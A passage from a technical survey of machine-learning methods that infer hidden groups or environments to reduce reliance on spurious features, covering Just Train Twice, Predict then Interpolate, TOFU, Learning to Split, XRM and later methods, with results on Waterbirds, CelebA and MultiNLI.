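Clustering can work because the model's prediction depends only on these features. If two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the model would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means the groups are at least partly separate in feature space.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, where group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3%. The clusters were far from pure. One Waterbirds cluster contained about 91% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only about 19% of it. On CelebA, clustering the features of a large pretrained network instead of the ERM model's features gave a cluster in which 93% of the images showed blond men, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. The ERM model's features worked better on the other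 datasets.

GEORGE needs no group annotations for model selection, because it picks the model with the best accuracy on its worst cluster. Its results still depend on the validation data. On Waterbirds, GEORGE reached 83.3% with the original, evenly split validation set, a gain of 22 points and the largest in the paper. It reached 76.2% when the validation images were reweighted to match the skewed training set.

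Clusters can also be informative by themselves. On a dataset of skin lesions, 70% of runs produced a cluster of benign lesions in which at least 77% had required a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The ERM model was less accurate on these harder cases than on the dataset overall. Group DRO did not clearly improve results on this dataset with either the clusters or the true groups.

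### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, simplify the use of mistakes as far as possible:

1. Train a reference model by ERM for a limited number of passes, and collect the training examples it misclassifies. This is the error set.
2. Train a new model by ERM on data in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example once.

The limit on the first step keeps the network from memorizing the exceptions. If it memorized them, the error set would be empty. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

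| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset. Its result on CivilComments needs the same caution as EIIL's, because balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO on that dataset.

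The error set on Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. The error rates that the team reports for each group imply that more than half of the set was waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. They were probably included because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's success comes from correcting the imbalance between labels. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group hardly changed the result (86%), which suggests that the method depends on the mix of groups rather than the particular images.

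Keeping the error set fixed also helps. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it from the new model's mistakes every ten passes, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%. An older method, CVaR DRO, goes further by training at every step on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. It reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it upweighted just 13% of the blond men, compared with about 95% for Just Train Twice.

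The main weakness of these methods is model selection. The results in the table come from settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group annotations. When the settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA for Just Train Twice, and to 44.1% and 24.4% for Learning from Failure. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 annotated validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. Annotating even a few images requires knowing what the spurious feature is.

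### Mistakes in a second environment

Errors within one dataset show what a model finds hard, which may have nothing to do with a spurious feature. Errors in a new environment can show what has changed. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021), in *Predict then Interpolate*, build a method on this difference, with three stages:

1. Train a separate classifier on each environment.
2. Apply each classifier to every other environment, and divide that environment into the examples it predicts correctly and those it gets wrong.
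3. Train the final model with group DRO, using all the resulting sets as groups.

With two environments, this gives four groups. If the original environments were the groups, worst-case training would still favour a spurious feature that predicts the label well in both.

In Colored MNIST, a classifier trained on environment B, where colour agrees with 90% of the labels, learns to predict the label from colour. Dividing environment A into the images this classifier gets right (80%) and those it gets wrong (20%) produces one set in which colour always agrees with the label and another in which it never does. Shape agrees with 75% of the labels in both sets. The next table shows mixtures of the two sets in different proportions.

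| Weight on correct predictions | Weight on wrong predictions | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 80% (environment A itself) | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

In the equal mixture, each misclassified image counts four times as much as a correctly classified one. Colour then predicts the label no better than chance, so a model trained on this mixture would have to use shape.

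Choosing the equal mixture directly requires knowing the spurious feature, but in this example group DRO leads to the same model. A classifier's accuracy on the equal mixture is the average of its accuracies on the two sets and cannot exceed 75%, so its accuracy on at least one set must be 75% or lower. Only the shape rule reaches 75% on both, so it is the model group DRO leads to. The colour rule is the worst possible choice for group DRO because it scores 100% on one set and 0% on the other.

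### When some mixture removes the correlation

Bao and colleagues prove a more general version for an invariant feature x1, a spurious feature x2 and a label y with two values. They treat a classifier's prediction as a random draw from the label probabilities it has learned. Applying the classifier from environment i to environment j then gives two distributions:

correct predictions: proportional to P_j(x1, x2, y) · P_i(y | x1, x2)

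wrong predictions: proportional to P_j(x1, x2, y) · P_i(1 − y | x1, x2)

Their Theorem 1 makes four assumptions:

- Each classifier has learned the true label probabilities in its own environment.
- Both labels are equally common in every environment and in every set of correct or wrong predictions.
- The two features are independent once the label is known.
- Each value of the spurious feature has the same overall frequency in both environments.

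Suppose the covariance between the spurious feature and the label is larger in environment i than in environment j. Then, by the theorem, this covariance is negative among the mistakes that i's classifier makes in j, and positive among the mistakes that j's classifier makes in i.

If the covariance is positive in environment j as a whole but negative among the mistakes there, some mixture of the two must have zero covariance, because the covariance changes gradually as weight moves from the whole environment to the mistakes. If the spurious correlation is negative in both environments, the same argument works with the mistakes in environment i.

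The right weight depends on the classifier. On Colored MNIST, correct predictions and mistakes should get equal weight if the classifier always picks the more likely label. If it instead draws its predictions at random, as in the theorem, colour agrees with the label in 95% of its correct predictions and 31% of its mistakes, so the correct predictions need a weight of 30%.

Group DRO does not need to find this weight, because it minimizes the largest loss among the sets, which is an upper bound on the loss on the ideal mixture. But if some other mixture has the highest loss, the final model may still use the spurious feature, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge.

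The assumptions are restrictive too. Without the last two, the paper proves only a bound on the covariance among the mistakes, which might not be negative. The division is also uninformative if the classifier makes no mistakes in the other environment. Finally, the theorem uses random predictions, while the algorithm uses a single predicted label for each example.

That difference matters when the invariant feature is the better predictor. With 5% label noise in Colored MNIST, a classifier trained on environment B relies on shape, so splitting environment A by the classifier's mistakes makes shape look spurious. Creager and colleagues found the same failure in EIIL, and it can occur even with real environments.

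### Results on text and images

Bao and colleagues ran controlled tests on beer reviews and on a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST with 25% label noise. The three review tasks were to predict whether the writer liked the beer's look, aroma or palate. The researchers added an artificial word to each review as the spurious feature. The colour or word agreed with the label in 90% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test data. The table gives test accuracy when the validation data came from a training environment.

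| Task | ERM | IRM | Predict then Interpolate | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.3% | 13.1% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| Beer: look | 61.0% | 63.3% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Beer: aroma | 52.0% | 53.3% | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| Beer: palate | 46.7% | 44.1% | 61.5% | 66.3% |

Predict then Interpolate beat IRM by 23.85 points on average. With validation data from the test environment, IRM improved to 45.4% on MNIST and 66.5% on palate, which fits the DomainBed finding that IRM depends heavily on the rule used to select a model. Predict then Interpolate had almost the same accuracy on MNIST with or without that validation data. Its groups put examples that contradict the spurious correlation directly into the training objective, so it relies less on validation data to reject a biased model.

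The divisions matched the theorem's prediction. On the three beer tasks, the correlation between the artificial word and the label was 0.80 in one training environment and 0.60 in the other, but between −0.80 and −0.93 among the mistakes. On MNIST, the corresponding correlation fell from 0.78 to −0.10. The team also tested 45 pairs of environments on the aroma task. Accuracy was higher when the environments differed more and when the artificial word agreed with fewer labels overall.

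Bao and colleagues then used environments defined by an attribute already in the data, and measured how well the models avoided relying on other attributes. In ASK2ME, a dataset of medical paper abstracts, the task is to predict whether an abstract contains information about the cancer risk of people with a gene mutation. The environments depend on whether the abstract mentions breast cancer. The other dataset is CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour, with women in one environment and men in the other. For each attribute, such as another disease or a hat, the team computed worst-group accuracy, then averaged it over all attributes.

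| Method | ASK2ME | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| IRM | 57.9% | 78.5% |
| Group DRO on environment and label | 67.3% | 84.3% |
| Predict then Interpolate | 74.2% | 87.0% |

On CelebA, ordinary group DRO with gender and hair colour as groups already achieved most of the gain over ERM. This is partly because only 2% of the men are blond, so the classifier trained on men predicted dark hair for every woman. Dividing the women by its mistakes therefore separated blond women from dark-haired ones, two of the groups that ordinary group DRO uses.

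The classifier trained on women divided the men more usefully. For 22 of 38 attributes on CelebA, and 13 of 15 on ASK2ME, the divisions produced sets in which the attribute correlated with the label in opposite directions. The benefit varied by attribute. For people wearing hats on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 53.9%, better than group DRO's 46.2% but worse than the 61.5% of another method that uses environments.

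### Carrying a spurious feature to a new task

Predict then Interpolate needs data from more than one environment, and methods that use only inputs and labels may discard the wrong feature. Bao and colleagues use a related task to learn which features are unreliable. For example, photographs of cows and camels from several environments can show that the background is unreliable. Knowing this should help a classifier tell sheep from antelopes, even if all of its pictures come from one environment.

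Reusing features from a robust model trained on one task, the source, does not make a model robust on a second task, the target, because the source model can ignore colour in its final prediction while its internal features still contain it. On MNIST, a robust model trained on odd digits reached 70.9% accuracy on that task. A model that reused its features for even digits reached 14.4% accuracy in the reversed test environment, close to the 12.3% of an ERM model trained from scratch.

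TOFU ("transfer of unstable features") transfers a description of what to ignore rather than what to use. Its first two steps apply Predict then Interpolate to the source task, dividing each source environment into the correct and wrong predictions of a classifier trained on another. TOFU then compares examples with the same label.

Let X1 and X2 be two batches of correctly predicted examples with one label, and X3 a batch of wrongly predicted examples with that label. Write Z̄(X) for the average value of the spurious feature in a batch. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for large enough batches,

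‖Z̄(X1) − Z̄(X2)‖ < ‖Z̄(X1) − Z̄(X3)‖

The spurious feature differs less between the two correct batches than between a correct batch and a wrong one. The theorem makes the same assumptions as the earlier one, and also assumes that the spurious feature is positively correlated with the label in both environments and that its values are equally common within each set of predictions.

In environment A of Colored MNIST, for example, count red as 1 and green as 0. Among images labelled 1, a colour-based classifier is right about the red ones and wrong about the green ones. Every correct batch averages 1 and every wrong batch averages 0, so the two distances in the theorem are 0 and 1. If the batches mixed both labels, correct and wrong predictions would each be half red and half green. All the averages would be about 0.5, and comparing them would reveal nothing about colour.

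TOFU uses this ordering to train a network f_Z, whose output should describe the spurious feature. Training minimizes a triplet loss, so called because it compares three batches:

max(0, δ + ‖f̄_Z(X1) − f̄_Z(X2)‖² − ‖f̄_Z(X1) − f̄_Z(X3)‖²)

Here f̄_Z(X) is the network's average output for a batch, and the team set δ to 0.3. If the squared distance is 0.1 between the correct batches and 0.2 between a correct batch and a wrong one, the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches zero once the second squared distance exceeds the first by at least 0.3. The network learns to place examples with similar spurious features close together, even though no one specifies what those features are.

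Two steps remain for the target task:

1. Apply f_Z to the target examples and divide those of each label into two clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each example to the nearest cluster centre.
2. Train the target classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

On Colored MNIST, ideal clusters would separate the red and green images of each label, giving the same groups as colour annotations would. TOFU clusters the validation data in the same way and selects the model by its performance on the worst cluster, so unlike Just Train Twice, it needs no group annotations in the target task.

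### Twelve transfers and a test on faces

Bao and colleagues tested 12 pairs of source and target tasks from MNIST, beer reviews, ASK2ME and Waterbirds. The table averages test accuracy over the pairs from each dataset. In joint training, one network learns both tasks at once.

| Dataset (number of pairs) | ERM | Joint training | TOFU | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2) | 11.0% | 10.9% | 68.0% | 68.3% |
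| Beer reviews (6) | 55.4% | 56.8% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| ASK2ME (2) | 75.5% | 66.5% | 80.7% | 81.6% |
| Waterbirds (2) | 78.5% | 90.8% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| All 12 pairs | 55.2% | 56.4% | 79.3% | 79.6% |

TOFU beat joint training, the best alternative on average, by 22.9 points and came within 0.3 points of group DRO with the true groups. Most of that average gain comes from MNIST and the beer reviews, where the team had inserted a simple spurious feature. On Waterbirds, the gain over joint training was about five points. Model selection probably also contributed, because the team chose settings for ERM and the other transfer methods by average validation accuracy.

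Comparing only examples with the same label also mattered in practice. Without this restriction, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 19.2% on even digits and from 73.5% to 50.3% on the transfer from aroma to palate.

CelebA was a harder test because many attributes could be spurious at once. The source task was to detect eyeglasses, with younger and older people as the two environments. The target task was to detect blond hair, with only older people in the training and validation data. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over 38 other attributes.

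| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 42.5% |
| EIIL | 57.6% |
| ERM | 61.0% |
| GEORGE | 63.3% |
| Best transfer method | 66.8% |
| TOFU | 84.9% |

TOFU beat the best alternative by 18.06 points. Of the three methods in the table that use only the target data, only GEORGE beat ERM, by just two points. None of the methods had gender labels, but TOFU's partition was more closely related to gender than EIIL's. The share of men differed by 14 points between TOFU's clusters and by 2 points between EIIL's environments.

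TOFU works only if the source and target tasks share the same spurious features, and the user has to judge whether they do. If one source task does not cover all of them, several together might. One experiment tested this on a target task with three digits and three colours. Each source task involved two of the colours, so f_Z could learn to distinguish only those two from it. With one source task, accuracy was between 49.8% and 57.8%, and two did no better. With all three, TOFU could separate every pair of colours, and its accuracy rose to 72.3%, compared with 72.7% for group DRO with the true groups.

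## Finding splits across which a model fails to generalize, 2022 to 2026

EIIL and Just Train Twice look for exceptions to the spurious correlation among a reference model's training mistakes, so they have to stop that model before it memorizes the exceptions. *Discovering Environments with XRM* reports that on Waterbirds, environments found this way gave group DRO a worst-group accuracy of 79% when the reference model stopped at the best moment, and 68% when it kept training. Finding that moment usually requires validation data with group annotations. Since 2022, several methods have used a model's failures on examples left out of its training, rather than its training mistakes.

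### Why held-out mistakes are more informative

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, explain the difference with a linear model much like Puli and colleagues'. One input, the animal, depends only on the label. A second, larger input, the background, agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and half of test examples. The other d inputs are noise.

Without the noise, the model learns the background first, then has to use the animal to classify the exceptions, and generalizes well. The noise lets it memorize the exceptions instead. The team proves this for a very large training set and a very small penalty on large weights.

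| | Accuracy on training examples | Predictions on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 100% | Match the animal |
| With noise | 100% | Match the background |

The result for noisy inputs requires d to be much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples, so that the noise in different examples hardly overlaps. The background must also be large compared with σ√(d/m), where σ is the size of the noise and m is the number of examples with their usual background. The model then learns the background faster than the noise.

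Neither of these two models makes mistakes on the training data, so training mistakes cannot distinguish them. On held-out examples, the model that relies on the background is wrong exactly when background and label disagree, so its mistakes would give the ideal partition. Networks trained on real images rely on the background less consistently. ERM classifies about 60% of even the worst group in Waterbirds correctly, so its held-out mistakes would miss many of the examples where background and label disagree.

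Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, add that a model can make training mistakes for reasons unrelated to spurious features. A network that is too small for its task, for example, makes mistakes on all kinds of examples. Its accuracy would be about equally low on training data and on held-out data from the same distribution. Bao and Barzilay therefore search for a split with a large gap between training and held-out accuracy.

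### The Splitter and the Predictor

The Learning to Split algorithm divides a dataset into a training part and a test part so that a model trained on the first fails on the second. Suppose the task is to tell polar bears from samoyeds, a white dog breed. If the training part contains polar bears in snow and samoyeds on grass, a model can classify every training image correctly by detecting snow, but will then fail on a test part with polar bears on grass.

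The algorithm uses two networks. The Splitter takes an example's input and label and outputs the probability that the example belongs in the training part. The Predictor is an ordinary classifier that sees only the input. They take turns:

1. Divide the data with the Splitter, which starts out dividing at random.
2. Train a new Predictor from scratch on the training part, keeping a third of that part aside to decide when to stop.
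3. Apply the Predictor to the test part and record which examples it classifies correctly.
4. Update the Splitter so that it moves correctly classified examples to the training part and leaves the mistakes in the test part.
5. Repeat until the gap in accuracy stops growing, which usually takes fewer than 50 rounds.

Starting each Predictor from scratch matters because a network that had already trained on an earlier split would still know some of the current test examples. The Splitter's loss has three terms:

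L = L_gap + Ω₁ + Ω₂

L_gap is the cross-entropy between the Splitter's probability for an example and a target, averaged over the test part. The target is 1 if the Predictor classified the example correctly and 0 otherwise.

The Splitter gives similar examples similar probabilities, so if it learns that polar bears on grass belong in the test part, it also moves those that were in the training part. Dividing the data by the Predictor's mistakes alone would miss the exceptions in the training part, because the Predictor was trained on them.

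### Two constraints on the split

A split can be difficult for reasons that have nothing to do with a spurious feature. If the training part contains only a handful of examples, the Predictor fails for lack of data. If it contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, the Predictor learns to answer "positive" every time and gets the whole test part wrong. The other two terms of the loss rule out these solutions:

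Ω₁ = KL( P(z) ‖ Bernoulli(0.75) )

Ω₂ = KL( P(y | z = 1) ‖ P(y) ) + KL( P(y | z = 0) ‖ P(y) )

Here z is 1 for examples in the training part and 0 for the rest. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Ω₁ controls the size of the split. It is 0 when the training part contains 75% of the data, 0.05 at 60% and 0.95 at 10%. Bao and Barzilay took the 75% figure from a study of social conventions and used it for every dataset, although the share of exceptions varies widely between them.

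Ω₂ keeps the mix of labels in each part close to the mix in the whole dataset. If the two labels are equally common, putting all the positive examples in one part and all the negative examples in the other gives Ω₂ = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. EIIL made exactly this division on CivilComments.

### What the learned splits contain

The gap was largest for MultiNLI (MNLI), the dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier built on the language model BERT reached 79.4% accuracy on the test part of a random split but 27.8% on the test part of the learned split, below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. It reached 93.6% on the training part of the learned split. Most training pairs with words like "never" and "nobody" were contradictions, while most test pairs with such words belonged to the other two classes. The algorithm produced this split without any information about these words.

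On Waterbirds, the training part had a stronger association between landbirds and land than the full dataset. The other datasets were CelebA, two sets of beer reviews and Tox21, a collection of 12,707 chemical compounds. The Tox21 task was to predict whether a compound is active in a test of the androgen receptor. The training part contained 58% of the active compounds, but only 17% of those that were also active in another toxicity test, ATAD5. Nobody had deliberately added that correlation to the data, and the algorithm was not given the ATAD5 results.

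Bao and Barzilay then trained classifiers with group DRO, treating each combination of label and part of the split as a group. They also used the Splitter to divide the validation data, so they could choose settings by worst-group accuracy without group annotations. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the true groups for methods that use no group annotations in training or validation.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
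|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.8% | 41.1% | 60.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 40.6% | 64.4% |
| EIIL | 64.5% | 41.7% | 64.7% |
| Learning to Split with group DRO | 86.1% | 83.3% | 72.1% |

The average gain over the best earlier method was 23.4 points. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.8% with ERM to 87.2%.

The Waterbirds result benefited from the benchmark's unusual validation set. Bao and Barzilay ran the search on the training and validation images together, which raised the share of birds on the wrong background from 5% to about 14%. With only the training data, the Splitter would have had far fewer such images to learn from.

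They also tested how much can be learned from annotated validation data. A classifier trained on the validation annotations identified the background in Waterbirds with 94.8% accuracy and the gender in CelebA with 97.7%. Group DRO, using groups based on these predictions, had a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. This was better than EIIL, Just Train Twice and other methods that used the same annotations only to choose settings. A method tuned on such data should therefore have to beat this simple baseline.

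### When a hard split is misleading

Learning to Split cannot find a spurious feature that has no exceptions in the data. If every polar bear is in snow and every samoyed is on grass, no split can show whether a classifier relies on the animal or the background.

Wrong labels cause the opposite problem, because a model trained on correct labels fails on wrong ones. Bao and Barzilay tested this by randomly changing some of the labels in MNIST. When 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, the algorithm put more than 99% of the wrong ones in the test part. It therefore detects labelling errors well, but running group DRO on the same split would push the classifier to memorize them.

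Splitting Colored MNIST by whether shape agrees with the label would make shape look spurious. It would also put 75% of the images in the training part, exactly the share that Ω₁ favours. The random starting split probably prevents this, because the first Predictor would rely on colour and misclassify images whose colour disagrees with the label.

### Cross-risk minimization

Training a new Predictor in every round is slow. One run of Learning to Split on Waterbirds took 20 hours on hardware where cross-risk minimization (XRM) took ten minutes. *Discovering Environments with XRM*, a 2023 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2024, obtains held-out predictions for the whole dataset by training two networks at once:

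1. Assign each training example at random to one of two identical networks, the twins.
2. Train each twin on its own half, giving the classes equal weight.
3. At every step, let each twin predict the labels of the other's half. If a held-out prediction differs from an example's current label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that depends on the twin's confidence.
4. After training, compare both twins' predictions with the original labels. Examples that at least one twin gets wrong form one environment, and the rest form the other.

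The probability in step 3 is

(p − 1/k) · k / (k − 1)

where p is the twin's confidence in its prediction and k is the number of classes. With two classes this is 2p − 1, so a prediction with 50% confidence never changes a label and one with 95% confidence does so nine times out of ten. Labels therefore hardly change at the start, when mistakes are random.

The method deliberately replaces correct labels with wrong ones. Without this step, the twins would classify roughly half of the exceptions correctly, which would spread the exceptions over both environments. Suppose both twins classify images in Colored MNIST purely by colour, with a confidence equal to colour's accuracy. This is 85% at first, so each image with the wrong colour gets a new label with probability 0.7. Colour then agrees with 95.5% of the labels, and with 99.6% after another round. Meanwhile, shape's agreement with the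 labels falls from 75% to about 67.5%, so shape becomes less useful for predicting them. In the end the labels match the colours, and comparing the twins' predictions with the original labels separates the images by whether colour and original label agree.

Step 4 covers every training example, since at least one twin has not trained on it. It also applies to validation data, which neither twin trained on.

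### Choosing settings by counting changed labels

XRM needs no early stopping, because the label changes settle down during training. On Waterbirds, almost all of them occurred in the two small groups. To choose hyperparameters, the team trains pairs of twins, with different settings for each pair, and keeps the pair with the most changed labels at the end. A label changes when a twin confidently misclassifies an example held out from its training, so the team treats a high count as evidence that the twins rely on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, the count rose and fell with the final worst-group accuracy, and many combinations of learning rate and weight penalty gave nearly the best result. The team then uses the inferred groups in the validation data to choose the settings and stopping point for Group DRO.

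The next table gives group DRO's worst-group accuracy with three kinds of groups, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Class labels as groups | Human annotations | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.7% | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 67.8% | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| MultiNLI | 68.9% | 75.3% | 72.8% |
| CivilComments | 65.5% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 10.0% | 10.2% | 69.5% |

The paper's introduction gives 87% for Waterbirds, but later papers often quote 88.1%, apparently from the preprint. Across the first four datasets combined, XRM achieved more than four fifths of the gain from human annotations. It does much better than human annotations on Colored MNIST because the annotations there are the two original environments, and worst-case training on those favours colour.

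In the image benchmarks, the twins were pretrained ResNet-50s in which only the final layer could learn. This simplicity may help explain both the speed and the twins' strong reliance on backgrounds.

XRM's results were less impressive on DomainBed. With CORAL as the learner, its environments gave about the same accuracy as the original ones on four of five datasets, but on DomainNet accuracy was 35.9% with XRM's environments and 42.0% with the original ones. Most of these datasets have several image styles, but XRM divides the data into only two groups, examples that were misclassified and examples that weren't.

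The team also applied XRM to CIFAR-10, which has no environment labels. The twins correctly classified planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes, while the planes and deer they misclassified had less typical surroundings. This suggests an unannotated correlation between class and background, but the experiment did not test whether removing it would improve a classifier.

### When XRM discards the wrong feature

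XRM assumes that a network learns the spurious feature fastest. The team tested this assumption on four versions of Colored MNIST, which varied in whether shape or colour was invariant and in which of the two was the better predictor in training.

| Invariant feature | Shape agrees with training labels | Colour agrees with training labels | ERM, test accuracy | XRM with group DRO, test accuracy |
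|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% |

XRM did well whenever shape was invariant, even when shape was also the better predictor, a case in which EIIL fails. When colour was invariant, XRM did much worse than ERM. The rows with the same training percentages describe the same pooled training data, so one can't tell from that data whether to use XRM or ERM.

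The rule for choosing hyperparameters depends on the same assumption. If a network learns the feature the user wants before any other, the twins with the most changed labels are the ones that rely on that feature most.

### Using held-out predictions without a partition

Bayat and colleagues use the outputs of XRM's twins directly instead of turning them into environments. During training, their method adds the logarithm of the held-out probabilities to the new network's outputs:

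loss = cross-entropy( softmax( f(x) + ln p̄(x) ), y )

Here f(x) is the new network's output for each class, and p̄(x) contains the twins' held-out probabilities, corrected for how often each prediction is right.

When an example has two possible labels, a new network that has learned nothing gives them equal outputs. If the held-out probability of the correct label is 0.9, the loss starts at 0.11, and learning the same feature as the twins would reduce it little. If that probability is 0.1, the loss starts at 2.30, and the network has to learn another feature to reduce it. This gives the exceptions more influence without a hard boundary between environments.

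Without any group annotations, worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.9% on CelebA, 73.0% on MultiNLI and 68.1% on CivilComments. The XRM results that Bayat and colleagues quote for comparison were within one percentage point on the first three datasets and four points higher on CivilComments, so the held-out predictions seem to matter more than whether a method converts them into a partition.

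### Fragile predictions after convergence

Kumar's blur test looks for exceptions in the training set after the network has memorized it. The idea is that the network classifies ordinary examples by a shared rule but fits each exception separately, so a small disturbance changes its predictions for exceptions more often. The test does not require holding out half the data or choosing when to stop training.

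Each class then has two inferred groups, the images whose prediction changed when they were blurred and those whose prediction did not. Kumar retrained the network from its original pretrained weights, sampling all the inferred groups equally often. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the groups came from annotations.

This recovered most of the possible gain even though most of the images the test flagged were not real exceptions. Kumar argues that these errors do little harm because they only give extra weight to some ordinary images. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land but only by 3.2 points, to 81.0%, for landbirds on water, well below the 89.7% achieved with annotations.

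The experiment used one dataset, one run and one strength of blur. Blurring removes fine detail but preserves colours and large shapes, so it suits a dataset whose spurious feature is a broad background. If the spurious feature were a texture, blurring might remove it, and the test could then flag ordinary images instead of exceptions.

### Keeping the partition inside the classifier

Most methods use the partition during training and then discard it. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) build it into the final model, a tree. The network first trains with one output for each class. Each output then splits into an "easy" branch for the training examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for those it misclassified. The network trains again to predict both class and branch, and the process can repeat. A prediction for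 a new image therefore includes an estimate of whether the image is an exception.

On Waterbirds, 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land reached the hard branch of their class, as did 73.3% of blond men on CelebA. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions showed that the easy waterbird branch relied mainly on the water and the hard one on the bird's body. Without group annotations, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, though average accuracy on CelebA was only 88.4%.

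Because the method relies on training mistakes, the first round must end with a network that mostly follows the spurious feature. Let ρ be the share of examples in which that feature agrees with the label, and ε the share in which the network's prediction departs from the feature. Garg and colleagues show that the share of real exceptions among the mistakes is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

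For ρ = 0.95, minority examples make up 72% of the hard branch if ε is 0.02 but only 32% if ε is 0.1. Even a small departure from the spurious feature can fill the hard branch with ordinary examples, because there are so many of them. The team also notes that the method fails if the features of the minority examples are easy to learn.

### Environments from the model in training

A separate reference model may rely on different features from the model that will use its partition. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mismatch by using the network it is training to partition the data. After a short period of ERM, it computes a prototype for each class, the average direction of that class's examples in the network's feature space. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. The half of the data with the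 lower margins becomes one environment, and the rest becomes the other. Training then continues with the penalties from both IRMv1 and V-REx.

If the exceptions have the lowest margins, they all fall in the lower half, which doubles their share. On Waterbirds their share would rise from 5% to only 10%, so the background would agree with the label for 90% of the examples in one environment and 100% in the other. This contrast is much weaker than the one XRM is designed to produce, though similar in size to the difference between the original environments of Colored MNIST.

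ProME reached 93.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but it used group annotations in the validation data for training as well as for choosing settings. After the main training, Wang and colleagues froze several saved versions of the network, fit a new final layer to each on the annotated validation images, and kept the best one. They also measured how much this step contributed to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

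| Version of the main training | Before refitting the final layer | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Partition by margin, from the model in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Partition by loss, from the model in training | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Partition by margin, from a separate frozen model | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| Partition by margin, no invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |

Partitioning the data with the model in training gave a ten-point advantage over using the frozen model, but refitting the final layer to the validation images removed it. After refitting, even training without an invariance penalty reached about the same accuracy. Refitting to balanced training data instead gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 92.5% for the validation images. ProME's high score is therefore mainly evidence for the value of annotated validation data, and only weak evidence for the quality of its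 partition.

### Learning transformations instead of subsets

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) replaces the partition with a range of possible changes to the data. On Colored MNIST, each environment corresponds to a value of e, the probability that an image's colour disagrees with its label. The method learns a probability distribution over e along with the classifier, and applies IRM, V-REx, group DRO or CORAL to environments drawn from that distribution. A further term penalizes distributions that move too far from a fixed starting distribution.

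With IRM, this method reached 72.3% accuracy in the reversed test environment of Colored MNIST, compared with 66.8% for IRM trained on the two usual environments. Without the penalty on the distribution, accuracy fell to 67.5% and the average e fell from 0.35 to 0.20, so training had drifted towards environments in which colour was more useful. On Waterbirds, the version with group DRO reached 87.8% worst-group accuracy.

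The learned environments alone may explain the gain on Colored MNIST, without IRM. An average e of 0.35 means that colour agrees with only 65% of the labels, while shape agrees with 75%, so even ERM should favour shape. Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that the user must still specify the family of transformations. For Colored MNIST, the user must know how to change the colour independently of the digit, and could then colour the digits at random and train with ERM.

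## What a dataset without environment labels cannot reveal, 2022 to 2026

XRM did well on Colored MNIST when shape was the invariant feature and badly when colour was, although the pooled training data were the same in both cases. A better search for a partition could not have fixed this, because inputs and labels alone do not determine which feature is spurious. Every method that infers a partition from them therefore relies on a further assumption.

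### The same images, two tasks

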